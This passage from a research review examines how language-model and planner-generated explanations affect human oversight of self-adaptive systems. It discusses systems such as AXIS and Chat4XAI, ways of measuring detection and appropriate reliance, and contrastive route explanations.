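Language models appeal to researchers because they can turn almost any record into readable text. The survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats greater transparency for a human on the loop as one of the main uses of language models, and lists code, logs and decision-making models among the things they could explain. They could also show a user the steps of a plan and their likely effects, so that the user can correct the steps. The survey found few studies in the self-adaptive systems field's own journals and conferences and drew heavily on neighbouring areas, so much of this is still potential.

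To explain why the dimmer fell, a program would put the measurements, the chosen action and the planner's scores into a prompt, along with instructions about the explanation's reader and length. The language model would write a two-sentence explanation. The operator could ask a follow-up question, which the program would send to the model with the same data.

*An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (Metzger, Bartel and Laufer, 2023) presents Chat4XAI, a chatbot built on ChatGPT. Metzger's group had already shown explanations visually in a dashboard called XRL-DINE. Unlike older dialogue systems, Chat4XAI does not need developers to write the possible questions and answers in advance, but this means nobody has checked its answers before an operator reads them.

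Metzger, Bartel and Laufer therefore tested the fidelity and stability (consistency) of the chatbot's explanations on an adaptive service. A chatbot needs both, because it can give the same wrong answer every time. They also list greater acceptance and trust among the reported benefits of natural-language explanations, though neither measures oversight.

Some follow-up questions have no answer in the data. If the operator asks, "Would you have added a server if it booted in 30 seconds?", the chatbot has to guess or run the planner again. *TalkToAgent* (2025) takes the second approach. Several language-model agents choose an explanation tool that fits the question, run it and describe the result. They can also turn a request for a different strategy into program code and compare the outcomes. With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right tool for 96.7% of questions. This figure doesn't measure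 how often the final explanation was correct, because a language model can choose the right tool and still misdescribe its output.

Another way to limit guessing is to give the language model a readable summary of the controller's behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a simple model to the agent's recorded behaviour in situations like the current one, then has a language model write an explanation from it. Language models and people both rated these explanations as more correct than those from the comparison methods. The approach needs only states and actions, so it would work on a controller bought from another company. But the simple model only approximates the controller, and the language model would present any errors in it as fluently as the correct parts.

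### AXIS: putting questions to a simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let the language model run its own experiments. Their system, AXIS, explains why a simulated self-driving car did something, such as change lanes. The language model receives a description of the scene and can send four types of query to the simulator:

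- "whatif" makes a vehicle take a different action at a given time.
- "remove" takes a vehicle out of the scene.
- "add" puts in a new vehicle with a starting point and a destination.
- "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

After each query, the simulator runs the altered scene, and the language model drafts an explanation from the result. The model can query and redraft up to ten times before writing a final version. In one scene, a car moved left as another merged into its path. A model's queries showed that the car stayed in its lane both when the other car didn't merge and when it wasn't there. These results are much better evidence that the merge caused the move than the order of events in a log.

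For SWIM, a "whatif" query could add the third server at the start of the spike, and an "add" query could include the extra visitors from a television advertisement. The operator would learn whether the decision would still be good if the forecast were wrong. If the simulator could use only the controller's forecast, every experiment would repeat any mistake in that forecast, and the explanation would make a bad decision look well tested.

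Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5 against one written by experts. It also used each explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options, which is a stricter test because a vague explanation doesn't help with prediction. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the language model explaining the scene without the simulator, then the figure for the same model with AXIS.

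| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Right about the goal | Right about the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| No explanation | – | 56% | 53% |

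Correctness rose for all five, but the comparison is biased towards AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues took an average of about five AXIS drafts and used the one that Claude had scored highest on preference and correctness, while the plain language model got one attempt. Picking the best of several drafts raises the score even if the simulator adds nothing. An operator also couldn't pick the best draft this way, because they would have no experts' explanation to compare the drafts with.

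The predictions are less affected, because they were not used to choose the draft. Goal predictions improved for four models, while predictions of the next action improved for two and got worse for three. Most of these percentages have a standard error of about ten points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

The result for Llama without the simulator may matter most for oversight, because it suggests that an explanation can seem reasonable and still leave the reader worse off than no explanation. Claude picked the right next action 53% of the time with no explanation, but only 27% of the time with Llama's, which is about what guessing would give. Yet Claude rated Llama's explanations slightly more correct than GPT-4.1's.

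Claude also rated how complete, satisfying, trustworthy and detailed the explanations were, and these ratings did not follow correctness either. With AXIS, Llama's correctness rose by 0.45 and its preference rating fell by the same amount. Claude often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may not want. Gyevnár and colleagues regard such ratings as biased and plan to compare them with those of human participants. The language models tested are now old, and current ones would probably choose better experiments.

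### Checking whether the text is true

Admoni writes in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that fluent text may not reflect the factors behind a decision. The fidelity of free text is hard to score because a program can't easily compare a paragraph with a neural network.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) avoids this problem by turning the text into rules. A language model describes the conditions under which the agent usually takes each action, and a program converts the description into rules that a computer can run. The researchers can then measure how well the rules match the agent's choices and how well the rules perform when they control the system in place of the agent.

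The second measurement is necessary because a high match can mean very little. Suppose a SWIM controller changes something in 60 of 1,000 recorded minutes. The explanation "the controller never changes anything" would match its behaviour 94% of the time. A far more informative set of rules might predict 45 of the 60 changes correctly and wrongly predict a change in 30 of the other minutes, for a match of 95.5%. The two scores are almost the same, but a controller that followed the first explanation would let the site collapse at the first big spike.

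In a controller such as POLARIS, a language model helps make adaptation decisions and can also explain them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much such self-explanations help an observer predict what a language model will do. The explanations improved predictions and contained information that the observer couldn't get from the model's inputs and outputs alone, but some were highly misleading and led to wrong predictions. The test used classification tasks, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with adaptation decisions.

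A team could check one stated reason at a time on its own system. Suppose POLARIS's explanation for not adding a server is that the spike would end before the server booted. Because a language model may not choose the same action every time, the team could replay the decision 20 times with the real boot time and 20 times with a boot time of five seconds. If POLARIS adds the server once in the first set and 18 times in the second, the boot time did affect the decision. If the two counts are about equal, the explanation was probably false.

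## Measuring oversight separately from trust

A replay test like this can show that an explanation is true, but not what operators do after reading it. Finding that out requires studies with people, and the field has no standard for what these should measure. Studies record anything from whether participants liked the explanations to whether they stopped a bad decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Most of the usual measures are only indirect evidence of such an impact.

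### Six measures, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks six outcomes by how directly they show better oversight. Each has an example item that a SWIM study could use.

| What the study measures | Example item | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Satisfaction and usefulness | "The explanation was useful" (1 to 5) | The explanation was fluent but false |
| 2. Stated trust | "I can rely on this controller" (1 to 5) | The controller doesn't deserve the trust |
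| 3. Comprehension | "Why did the controller not add a server?" (four options) | The operator knows the reason but not that the forecast behind it is wrong |
| 4. Prediction | "Traffic rises by another 20%. What will the controller do next?" | The operator foresees a bad action without seeing that it is bad |
| 5. Reliance | Does the operator leave the dimmer change in place? | The operator accepts wrong decisions too |
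| 6. Detection and timely correction | The forecast has missed a long spike. Does the operator add a server within 60 seconds? | The operator would miss other kinds of error |

Ratings are among the weaker measures of oversight because people can feel sure of a wrong judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to work with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants handed in the code without fixing the defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of these they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

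Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These were higher on tasks where they caught the defect (4.14 out of 5) than on tasks where they missed it (3.49). But the rating was useful only for comparing a person's answer with their own usual answers. Someone who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily more thorough than someone who gave low ones, so the rating would be a poor way to compare a group that saw explanations with one that didn't.

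Comprehension questions are better evidence because they have right answers. Prediction is a stricter test, but an operator might correctly predict that the controller will lower the dimmer during every spike and still not notice the one spike when it shouldn't.

Reliance ranks higher because it records what operators do, but an overall acceptance rate combines acceptances of right and wrong decisions. The rate becomes useful when researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong decisions, which is how they measure detection. Timing also matters, because an operator who adds the missing server after ten minutes of slow pages has detected the error too late to prevent most of the damage.

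### When acceptance rises and detection falls

In a hypothetical example, a controller makes 100 decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group of operators judges them without explanations and another with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong decisions accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 94% |
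| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 80 | 82 |
| Wrong decisions detected | 50% | 20% |
| Total cost, if a missed error costs 10 and a wrongful rejection 1 | 110 | 162 |

The explanations prevent eight wrongful rejections but cause six more missed errors. They do net good if the two mistakes are equally harmful, but net harm if a missed error is more than about 1.33 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. A study that reported only acceptance, or only the number of correct judgements, would make the explanations look beneficial in both cases.

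An experiment on loan applications had a similar result. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge ten applications each, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) A control group saw only the prediction. Four other groups could also explore explanations, through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces.

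Final agreement with the AI was 74% in the control group and between 85% and 89% in the other groups. Accuracy was 62% in the control group and between 63% and 67% in the others, and the differences were not significant. When participants had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, those in the control group kept the right answer 57% of the time, compared with only 11% to 29% in the groups with explanations.

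Asking these participants for their opinions would not have revealed the problem, because higher ratings for understanding, usefulness and trust were associated with more over-reliance. The comprehension test, in which He and colleagues compared the three features each participant considered most important with the ones that had most influenced the AI, was a better indicator. People who used the chat interface built on a language model did worst on this test, and they were also the group that kept the right answer only 11% of the time.

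### Sensitivity and bias

Operators might accept more decisions because they have got better at recognising the right ones, or because they have become less inclined to object to anything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for people who look for errors in an AI system's output.

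The theory assumes that each decision gives the operator some impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions from right decisions form one bell curve and those from wrong decisions form another, with the same spread but a higher average. The curves overlap, so the operator has to set a threshold and reject whatever looks worse than that. Two rates describe the result. The hit rate H is the share of wrong decisions the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right decisions the operator rejects. From these come sensitivity, d′, and bias, c:

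d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two curves. When it is zero, the operator can't tell right decisions from wrong ones. Bias gives the position of the threshold. Here a positive value means the operator leans towards accepting, and a negative value towards rejecting.

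| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| With explanations | 0.20 | 0.025 | 1.12 | 1.40 |

Sensitivity is almost the same in both groups. In this example, the explanations made operators more willing to accept decisions but no better at identifying the wrong ones.

Whether that is bad depends on the stakes and on how often the controller is wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. If only mistakes carry a cost, it comes to:

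β = (share of right decisions ÷ share of wrong decisions) × (cost of a wrongful rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

The operator should reject a decision when the impression it gives is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. In the example, β = 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so operators should reject even some decisions that look more right than wrong. The corresponding bias is ln(β) ÷ d′, or about −0.8. Operators with that bias and the first group's sensitivity would catch about 18 of the 20 wrong decisions and reject 47 of the 80 right ones, reducing the total cost to about 64. Rejecting everything would cost 80, still less than either group managed. A controller that is wrong this often, with errors this costly, should probably not act without approval.

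If the controller were more reliable, with only 2% of its decisions wrong, β would rise to 4.9 and the best bias would be about 1.4, which matches the operators' bias with explanations. Assuming the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, explanations would reduce the cost per 1,000 decisions from about 223 to 185, excluding the time spent reading them. Operators would still miss 16 of the 20 errors, but they would reject nearly a hundred fewer sound decisions. A study therefore has to report both rates, because readers can't tell from the hit rate alone whether the explanations would help on a system with a different error rate.

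### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

Researchers who build self-adaptive systems often want people to trust those systems, but they mean different things by trust. *Towards Understanding Trust in Self-adaptive Systems* (Van Landuyt, Halász and colleagues, 2024) studied 16 articles from SEAMS, a conference series on the engineering of such systems. It found no clear view of the state of the art, although SEAMS researchers had been working on trust for over a decade. The paper sets out which quality attributes trust influences, which participants have a role in establishing it, and how researchers have described or measured it. These all vary, so a claim that "the explanations increased trust" is hard to interpret without knowing who trusted what and how the study measured it.

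Law, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) distinguish trust, the user's belief that the system will be helpful and safe in a given scenario, from trustworthiness, the corresponding property of the system. Trust is calibrated when the two match. Both can change, so an operator whose trust was calibrated in March may trust the controller too much in April if its traffic predictor has got worse.

Raising trust is the right aim only if people trust a system less than it deserves, which does happen. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time, but people who had first reached a different answer adopted the AI's correct one in only 34% of cases. They would have done better by relying on the AI more, even if they got no better at telling good advice from bad. Four of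 the datasets also included explanations, in 16 versions, and these produced no clear overall pattern in either people's ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity) or their general tendency to rely on the AI (bias).

Operators need trust that varies with the situation, such as confidence in the forecast when traffic changes slowly and doubt when it rises fast. Matching trust to the controller's average performance isn't enough. In the illustration, the group without explanations accepted 80% of decisions from a controller that was right 80% of the time. Their trust looks perfectly calibrated, but they missed half the errors. An operator who rejected every fifth decision without looking would score just as well on calibration and miss about 16 of 20 errors.

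Recent research calls this appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. In 20 of them participants made their own decision first, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. This allows two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
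- Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. (This is the figure that fell so sharply in the loan experiment.)

Both leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred from those cases. The drawback of the two-step version is that participants decide first, whereas an operator on the loop usually sees a decision only after the controller has made it. Deciding first may also make participants more alert than they would be on a shift. For SWIM, it seems better to run the main test the way operators work and use the two-step version separately to find out why they made mistakes.

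Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct. Suppose the evidence gives a 95% chance that a spike will be short, so the controller waits, but the spike lasts an hour. An operator with no other information was right to accept that decision, although the usual measure would count it as over-reliance. Instead of counting mistakes, Guo and colleagues measure the difference between people's payoffs and those of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information.

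They then divide the shortfall into the part that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the part that comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The two parts may need different remedies. Operators who misjudge how reliable the controller is may only need to see its record. Operators who know its record but still can't pick out the bad decisions may need better information about each decision, or more reason to study the information they already have.

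### Designing a sound study

Both groups should see the same raw data, including the forecast and any confidence score, because a single number might help as much as an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them the model's confidence.

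Researchers also have to know which decisions are wrong, so they plant errors. To meet Guo and colleagues' objection, each planted error should be one that an operator could recognise from the available information, such as a list of advertising campaigns. A study needs several kinds of error, because some are far harder to find than others and researchers could learn little about those from a single easy one. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

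The hardest choice is how many errors to plant. Half the decisions in the test proposed earlier for SWIM are unsound, which may keep operators unusually alert. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that alertness can fade quickly.

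Testing operators at realistic error rates takes a long time. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in detection from 50% to 20%, a study needs roughly 39 wrong decisions in each group. If 2% of decisions are wrong, each group must judge 1,950 decisions, which would take 20 operators more than an hour and a half each at one decision a minute. Finding a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 16 hours each. Both estimates treat every judgement as independent, so a real study would need somewhat more decisions. One compromise is to run the test at two error rates, perhaps 20% and 5%, and see whether the result changes.

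With so few errors per person, the formulas for sensitivity and bias also need a small correction. An operator who sees two errors and catches both has a hit rate of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which gives 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. The false-alarm rate is corrected in the same way.

The study should include time pressure because checking takes time. The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Without a deadline, a long explanation might raise detection only because participants have unlimited time to study it. If the SWIM operator has 60 seconds, that time must include reading the explanation, and researchers should count a later correction as a miss.

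The participants should be trained operators. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Among the programmers, the six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups are small. Practice may also matter, since participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Researchers should therefore train both groups until their performance levels off, or they may measure how fast people learn the interface.

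Finally, a study should record workload. A common tool is the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which covers mental demand, time pressure and effort, among other things. Dissanayake and colleagues gave it to participants after every task. They also recorded heart and breathing data with a watch, but none of it reliably separated caught defects from missed ones. A second duty, such as answering alarms from another system, would give researchers a more concrete measure. If explanations help operators catch one more bad decision in SWIM but make them miss two alarms elsewhere, the company is no better off.

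### When cheaper measures are enough

Few teams could run such a study for every prototype. *Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a systematic review, found only a few publications whose approaches had been empirically evaluated at all. Requiring a full test with operators would reduce that number further, and teams would spend their operators' time on explanations with obvious faults.

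Measures that need no participants can find many of those faults first. They include a fidelity check and the measures that Gajcin and colleagues built into EARL, such as answer time and coverage. After that, a short quiz given to ten colleagues could show that everybody misreads "on hold until 20:04" as a server fault. Even satisfaction ratings are useful, since operators may switch off a display that annoys them.

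The early tests can also lead a team to reject a useful explanation. A bare warning such as "Forecast unreliable: check the campaign list" explains almost nothing about the controller, so its readers would do badly on comprehension and prediction questions. Yet it might lead to more timely corrections than a full account of the planner's scores. A team can safely use the early tests to discard explanations that are false, late or unreadable, but it should choose among the rest by how well operators perform with them.

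## Randomised experiments on contrastive explanations from planners

To compare explanations by how well people perform with them, researchers need a task in which some decisions are wrong and participants can detect the errors. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) built such a task around a delivery robot. They randomly assigned people to see the robot's planned routes with or without contrastive explanations, then counted how often each group could tell whether a route suited a given set of priorities.

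The robot has to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of areas where people work, and often no route is best for all three. Its planner trades off these aims, much as a SWIM controller trades off response time, revenue and cost.

### How the planner finds alternatives

Sukkerd and colleagues describe the robot's task as a Markov decision process. A planner needs only one combined cost for each action, but nobody can tell from a total of 26 how much came from travel time and how much from risk. The robot's designer therefore has to define each quality attribute separately and link it to the facts that determine it. Every movement in the model has a distance, which affects travel time, and an obstacle density, which affects the chance of a collision. Every location is public, semi-private or private, which determines how intrusive the robot is there.

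The cost of a plan π is a weighted sum:

C(π) = k₁ · Q₁(π) + k₂ · Q₂(π) + k₃ · Q₃(π)

Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness over the whole trip, and each weight k is the cost of one unit. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, and a score of 7.4 would mean nothing to a reader, so the explanation gives the number of places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive.

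The planner chooses the plan with the lowest cost. To explain the choice, the program needs alternatives that a sensible person might have preferred, so it uses only Pareto-optimal plans. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan improves one attribute without making another worse. The program takes each attribute i in turn and solves a second planning problem, which in simplified form is:

minimise Σ kⱼ · Qⱼ(π) over the other attributes j, plus a small k′ · Qᵢ(π)

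subject to Qᵢ(π) ≤ qᵢ − δᵢ

Here qᵢ is the attribute's value in the chosen plan and δᵢ is the target improvement. The solution is the plan that achieves this improvement while worsening the other attributes as little as possible.

Suppose the robot has five routes to choose from, and its weights are $1 a minute and $20 a collision. (The routes are invented, and the example leaves out intrusiveness.)

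| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Cost at $20 a collision | Cost at $10 a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.80 | **26.00** | 18.00 |
| B | 5 | 1.20 | 29.00 | **17.00** |
| C | 9.5 | 0.83 | 26.10 | 17.80 |
| D | 5 | 1.60 | 37.00 | 21.00 |
| E | 15 | 0.70 | 29.00 | 22.00 |

The robot chooses A. If the program looks for a route at least four minutes faster, B and D qualify, and it selects B because B has fewer collisions. If it looks for a route with at least 0.1 fewer collisions, it finds E.

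The size of δ affects how informative the comparison is. If the program required an improvement of only half a minute, it would select C, and a reader would learn little from comparing two nearly identical routes. If it required six minutes, no route would qualify. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the program accept a smaller improvement with a penalty, but they leave the choice of δ and the penalty to whoever applies the method.

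They also require a plan with one fixed action in each state. Standard methods for constrained problems can return a plan with instructions such as "turn left with probability 0.3", which is hard to describe and poorly suited to a trip that the robot makes only once.

A sentence template then turns the figures into text. For route B, it would produce something like this:

> I could shorten the trip by 5 minutes by taking route B instead. However, this would increase the expected number of collisions by 0.4. I decided not to do that because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions.

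A second passage would cover route E. If the chosen route is already the best on some attribute, the explanation simply states this.

These sentences have high fidelity because the program calculates them with the same model and weights that produced the plan. The phrase "I decided not to do that" is slightly misleading, since the planner may not have evaluated route B before the program looked for alternatives, but B would have scored worse. The comparison covers whole plans, whereas reward decomposition, used with learning controllers, splits up the score of a single action.

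Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2018) had proposed the basic approach in a workshop paper, *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, and demonstrated it on a mobile robot. Their 2020 paper added the full method for computing alternatives and the test with people.

### Working out the robot's priorities

The explanation doesn't include the weights, but a reader can work out limits on them. Rejecting a plan that would save five minutes but add 0.4 collisions makes sense only if a collision is weighted at least 12.5 times as heavily as a minute. The ratio can be at most 50, because the planner also rejected a plan that would take five more minutes and avoid 0.1 collisions.

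A user who values a collision at $20 will agree with the robot, since A costs $26 and B costs $29. A user who values it at $10 would have chosen B, which the robot rejected, because B costs $17 and A costs $18. The explanation reassures the first user and shows the second that the robot's weights are wrong for them. Without it, both users would see only a 10-minute route with 0.8 expected collisions, and would have to search the map for something better.

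The explanation can fail to reveal a small mismatch. For a user who puts the cost of a collision at $15, the best route is C, but neither alternative in the explanation beats A. This user would wrongly approve A, but would lose only five cents.

Wrong facts are a bigger problem, because the explanation repeats them. If someone has cleared the boxes from a corridor since the robot last updated its map, the collision figures will be wrong for every route that uses it. In SWIM, the template could produce "I could show recommendations on every page by adding a server. However, this would keep the response time above its limit for another three minutes." An operator who knows that revenue matters more than speed tonight could object to that, but the explanation would not help an operator check the traffic forecast, because its figures are calculated from that forecast. The method is better suited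 to mistakes like the one in the Remote Data Mirroring network, which kept applying priorities that no longer fitted the conditions.

The template's last sentence also assumes a weighted sum. Under Moreno and colleagues' utility function for SWIM, the controller never makes the trade-off that "not worth it" describes, so the designer would need different wording, such as "because the response time limit comes first".

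### The experiment

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, to treat as their own preferences. For each of three routes, all on different maps, they then said whether it was the best available under those prices and how confident they were.

Half of the 48 questions in the study used the best route for the participant's price list. For the other half, the researchers calculated the route with different weights, so a better one existed. This let them directly measure how well participants detected wrong decisions.

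Both groups saw the route on the map and its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The explanation group also saw one to three alternatives with the template text. To check that participants understood the task, the researchers asked them to calculate the cost of each proposed route and included one easy question. They excluded seven people who gave unreasonable answers, leaving 49 in the control group and 50 in the explanation group.

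Explanations raised the odds of a correct judgement by the factor of 3.8 that Garlan reported (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper's discussion describes people with explanations as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but that is true only of the odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The statistical model gives the probability for an average participant and an average question:

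P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = 0.75 + 1.34 · (explanation) − 1.01 · (misaligned route)

Each term in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the resulting probabilities and the sensitivity and bias calculated from them using signal detection theory.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a route that fits the price list | 68% | 89% |
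| Rejects a route that doesn't fit | 44% | 75% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 82% |
| Approves overall | 62% | 57% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.30 | 1.89 |
| Bias c | 0.31 | 0.28 |

People with explanations were about 1.3 times as likely to be right about a suitable route and 1.7 times as likely for an unsuitable one. If we treat the 44% as exact, the confidence interval for the 75% is 61% to 85%.

Without explanations, participants did slightly worse than chance on unsuitable routes. Garlan attributes this to a tendency to agree with the robot when it gives no explanation. Explanations hardly changed the overall approval rate, so a study that measured only approval would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

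The bias figures need careful interpretation because the model assumes that explanations help equally with suitable and unsuitable routes, which almost guarantees a similar bias in both groups. Sukkerd and colleagues did test this assumption and found no significant difference in how much explanations helped with the two kinds of route. If explanations had only made people more critical, participants would have got better at rejecting unsuitable routes and worse at approving suitable ones.

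Confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. Accuracy rose too, so this increase is less worrying than it would otherwise be. But participants were about as confident when they judged an unsuitable route as when they judged a suitable one, so their confidence ratings would not have shown which approvals to check again.

The earlier calculation of when an explanation is worth an operator's time assumed that explanations would raise the rate of wrongful overrides, but in this experiment wrongful rejections fell from 32% to 11%. If we put the experiment's rates into the formula and keep the invented costs, explaining is worthwhile at every error rate, because the fall in wrongful rejections alone outweighs the delay. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because working operators probably override less than a third of a controller's sound decisions even without explanations.

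### How far the result carries over to operators

Random assignment makes it likely that the explanations caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which part of them did. Participants in the explanation group who received an unsuitable route could often see a better one on the same screen, with its figures. They could multiply those figures by their prices, notice that the total was lower and answer "no" without understanding anything about how the robot plans. The control group had to find the better route on the map.

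This may not matter much for oversight, since an operator who rejects a bad plan because a better one is on the screen has still rejected it. It does matter for screen design, because a plain table of alternatives might work as well as the sentences. A third group given such a table would have settled whether it does.

Users' ability to check the robot's decisions may also explain why the result differs so much from that of the loan experiment by He and colleagues, in which people with explanations were more likely to give up a correct answer. Those participants could see which features had influenced the AI but could not independently test its prediction. The robot's users had a price list and the figures for another option, which together were enough to prove the robot wrong.

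The researchers assigned exact preferences so that every question would have a right answer, but real operators can rarely put an exact price on each outcome. Their priorities are usually vague and may change during an incident. An operator who thinks that "revenue matters a lot tonight" can't calculate whether an extra server is worth it.

The participants were also lay people who could use a calculator and had no deadline. Comparing three alternatives on three attributes takes nine multiplications, which would use most of the minute a SWIM operator has. Half of the routes were wrong, so participants had good reason to look for problems. Each participant judged only three routes and the easy one, which is too few to show whether people would still read the explanations after a week.

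The SWIM test proposed earlier could include bad weights as well as bad forecasts. Contrastive explanations would probably help much less with bad forecasts, because every alternative would contain the same mistake.

### Ratings of contrastive explanations

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to rate explanations of a robot's route across a grid. Every route was good, with no planted mistakes for participants to catch, so the study provides little evidence about oversight.

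The explanations combined three ingredients:

- Selectiveness: the text covers only critical points, where the choice of action makes a large difference. In one example, going east leaves about 5.7 expected moves to the destination and going south leaves 9.7, so that square is critical.
- Responsibility: the text gives the effect on the outcome, as in "because it leads to the shortest route".
- Constrictiveness: the text compares how many choices each action leaves open for later.

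Each person rated seven versions, ranging from no explanation to a list of every move to a full contrastive explanation with all three ingredients, on three maps. Reasons based on responsibility or constrictiveness raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but covering only the critical points lowered them. The researchers had hypothesised that the full version would increase understanding. It did not, although according to the paper's abstract contrastive explanations can help to increase it. The statistical test appears to treat all 2,100 ratings as independent, though each participant gave 21, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

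The result for selectiveness weakens the case for a controller that explains only its doubtful decisions. When participants had to choose between a list of every move and a list of only the critical ones, 57.7% preferred the full list and 26.3% the short one. However, people spent less time on the short explanations, and a preference for more detail on a small map doesn't mean that operators would want or use it during an outage.

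### Letting people ask "why not?"

Sukkerd and colleagues' program chooses the alternatives itself, which helps operators who don't suspect a problem. But operators who have a particular alternative in mind need to be able to ask about it.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn such a question into a constraint. If the user asks why the plan uses truck 1 and not truck 2, the program requires truck 2, plans again and shows how the two plans differ. The user can then add another constraint or go back. If the new plan is better, the program should report that, since the original planner may not have found this plan.

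The researchers showed 15 participants videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. They classed 151 of these (89.9%) as contrastive questions about decisions in the plan. That figure depends on a broad definition, because the largest group, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used", and almost any "why" question fits that form. Only 17 asked why the plan left an action out, which is what the SWIM operator wants to know about the third server. For two of the three videos, the researchers had also told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan.

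Garlan's group was working on similar questions in 2021. Its planned system could handle requests that describe behaviour over time, such as having the robot wait until somebody moves an obstacle. The planner would find the best plan that meets the request, and the explanation would describe the consequences. The group intended to test this with the same price-list task.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested another kind of answer in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. Their program works out which goals can't be achieved together. In one task, participants planned a parent's afternoon of shopping, sports and music lessons. Someone who asked, "Why can I not go shopping before sports?" might learn that the child would then miss the music lesson. The answer involves no weights, so it would suit the strict limit in Moreno and colleagues' utility function. In SWIM, the answer could be "Because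 you can't have recommendations on every page, a response time under 750 milliseconds and only two servers."

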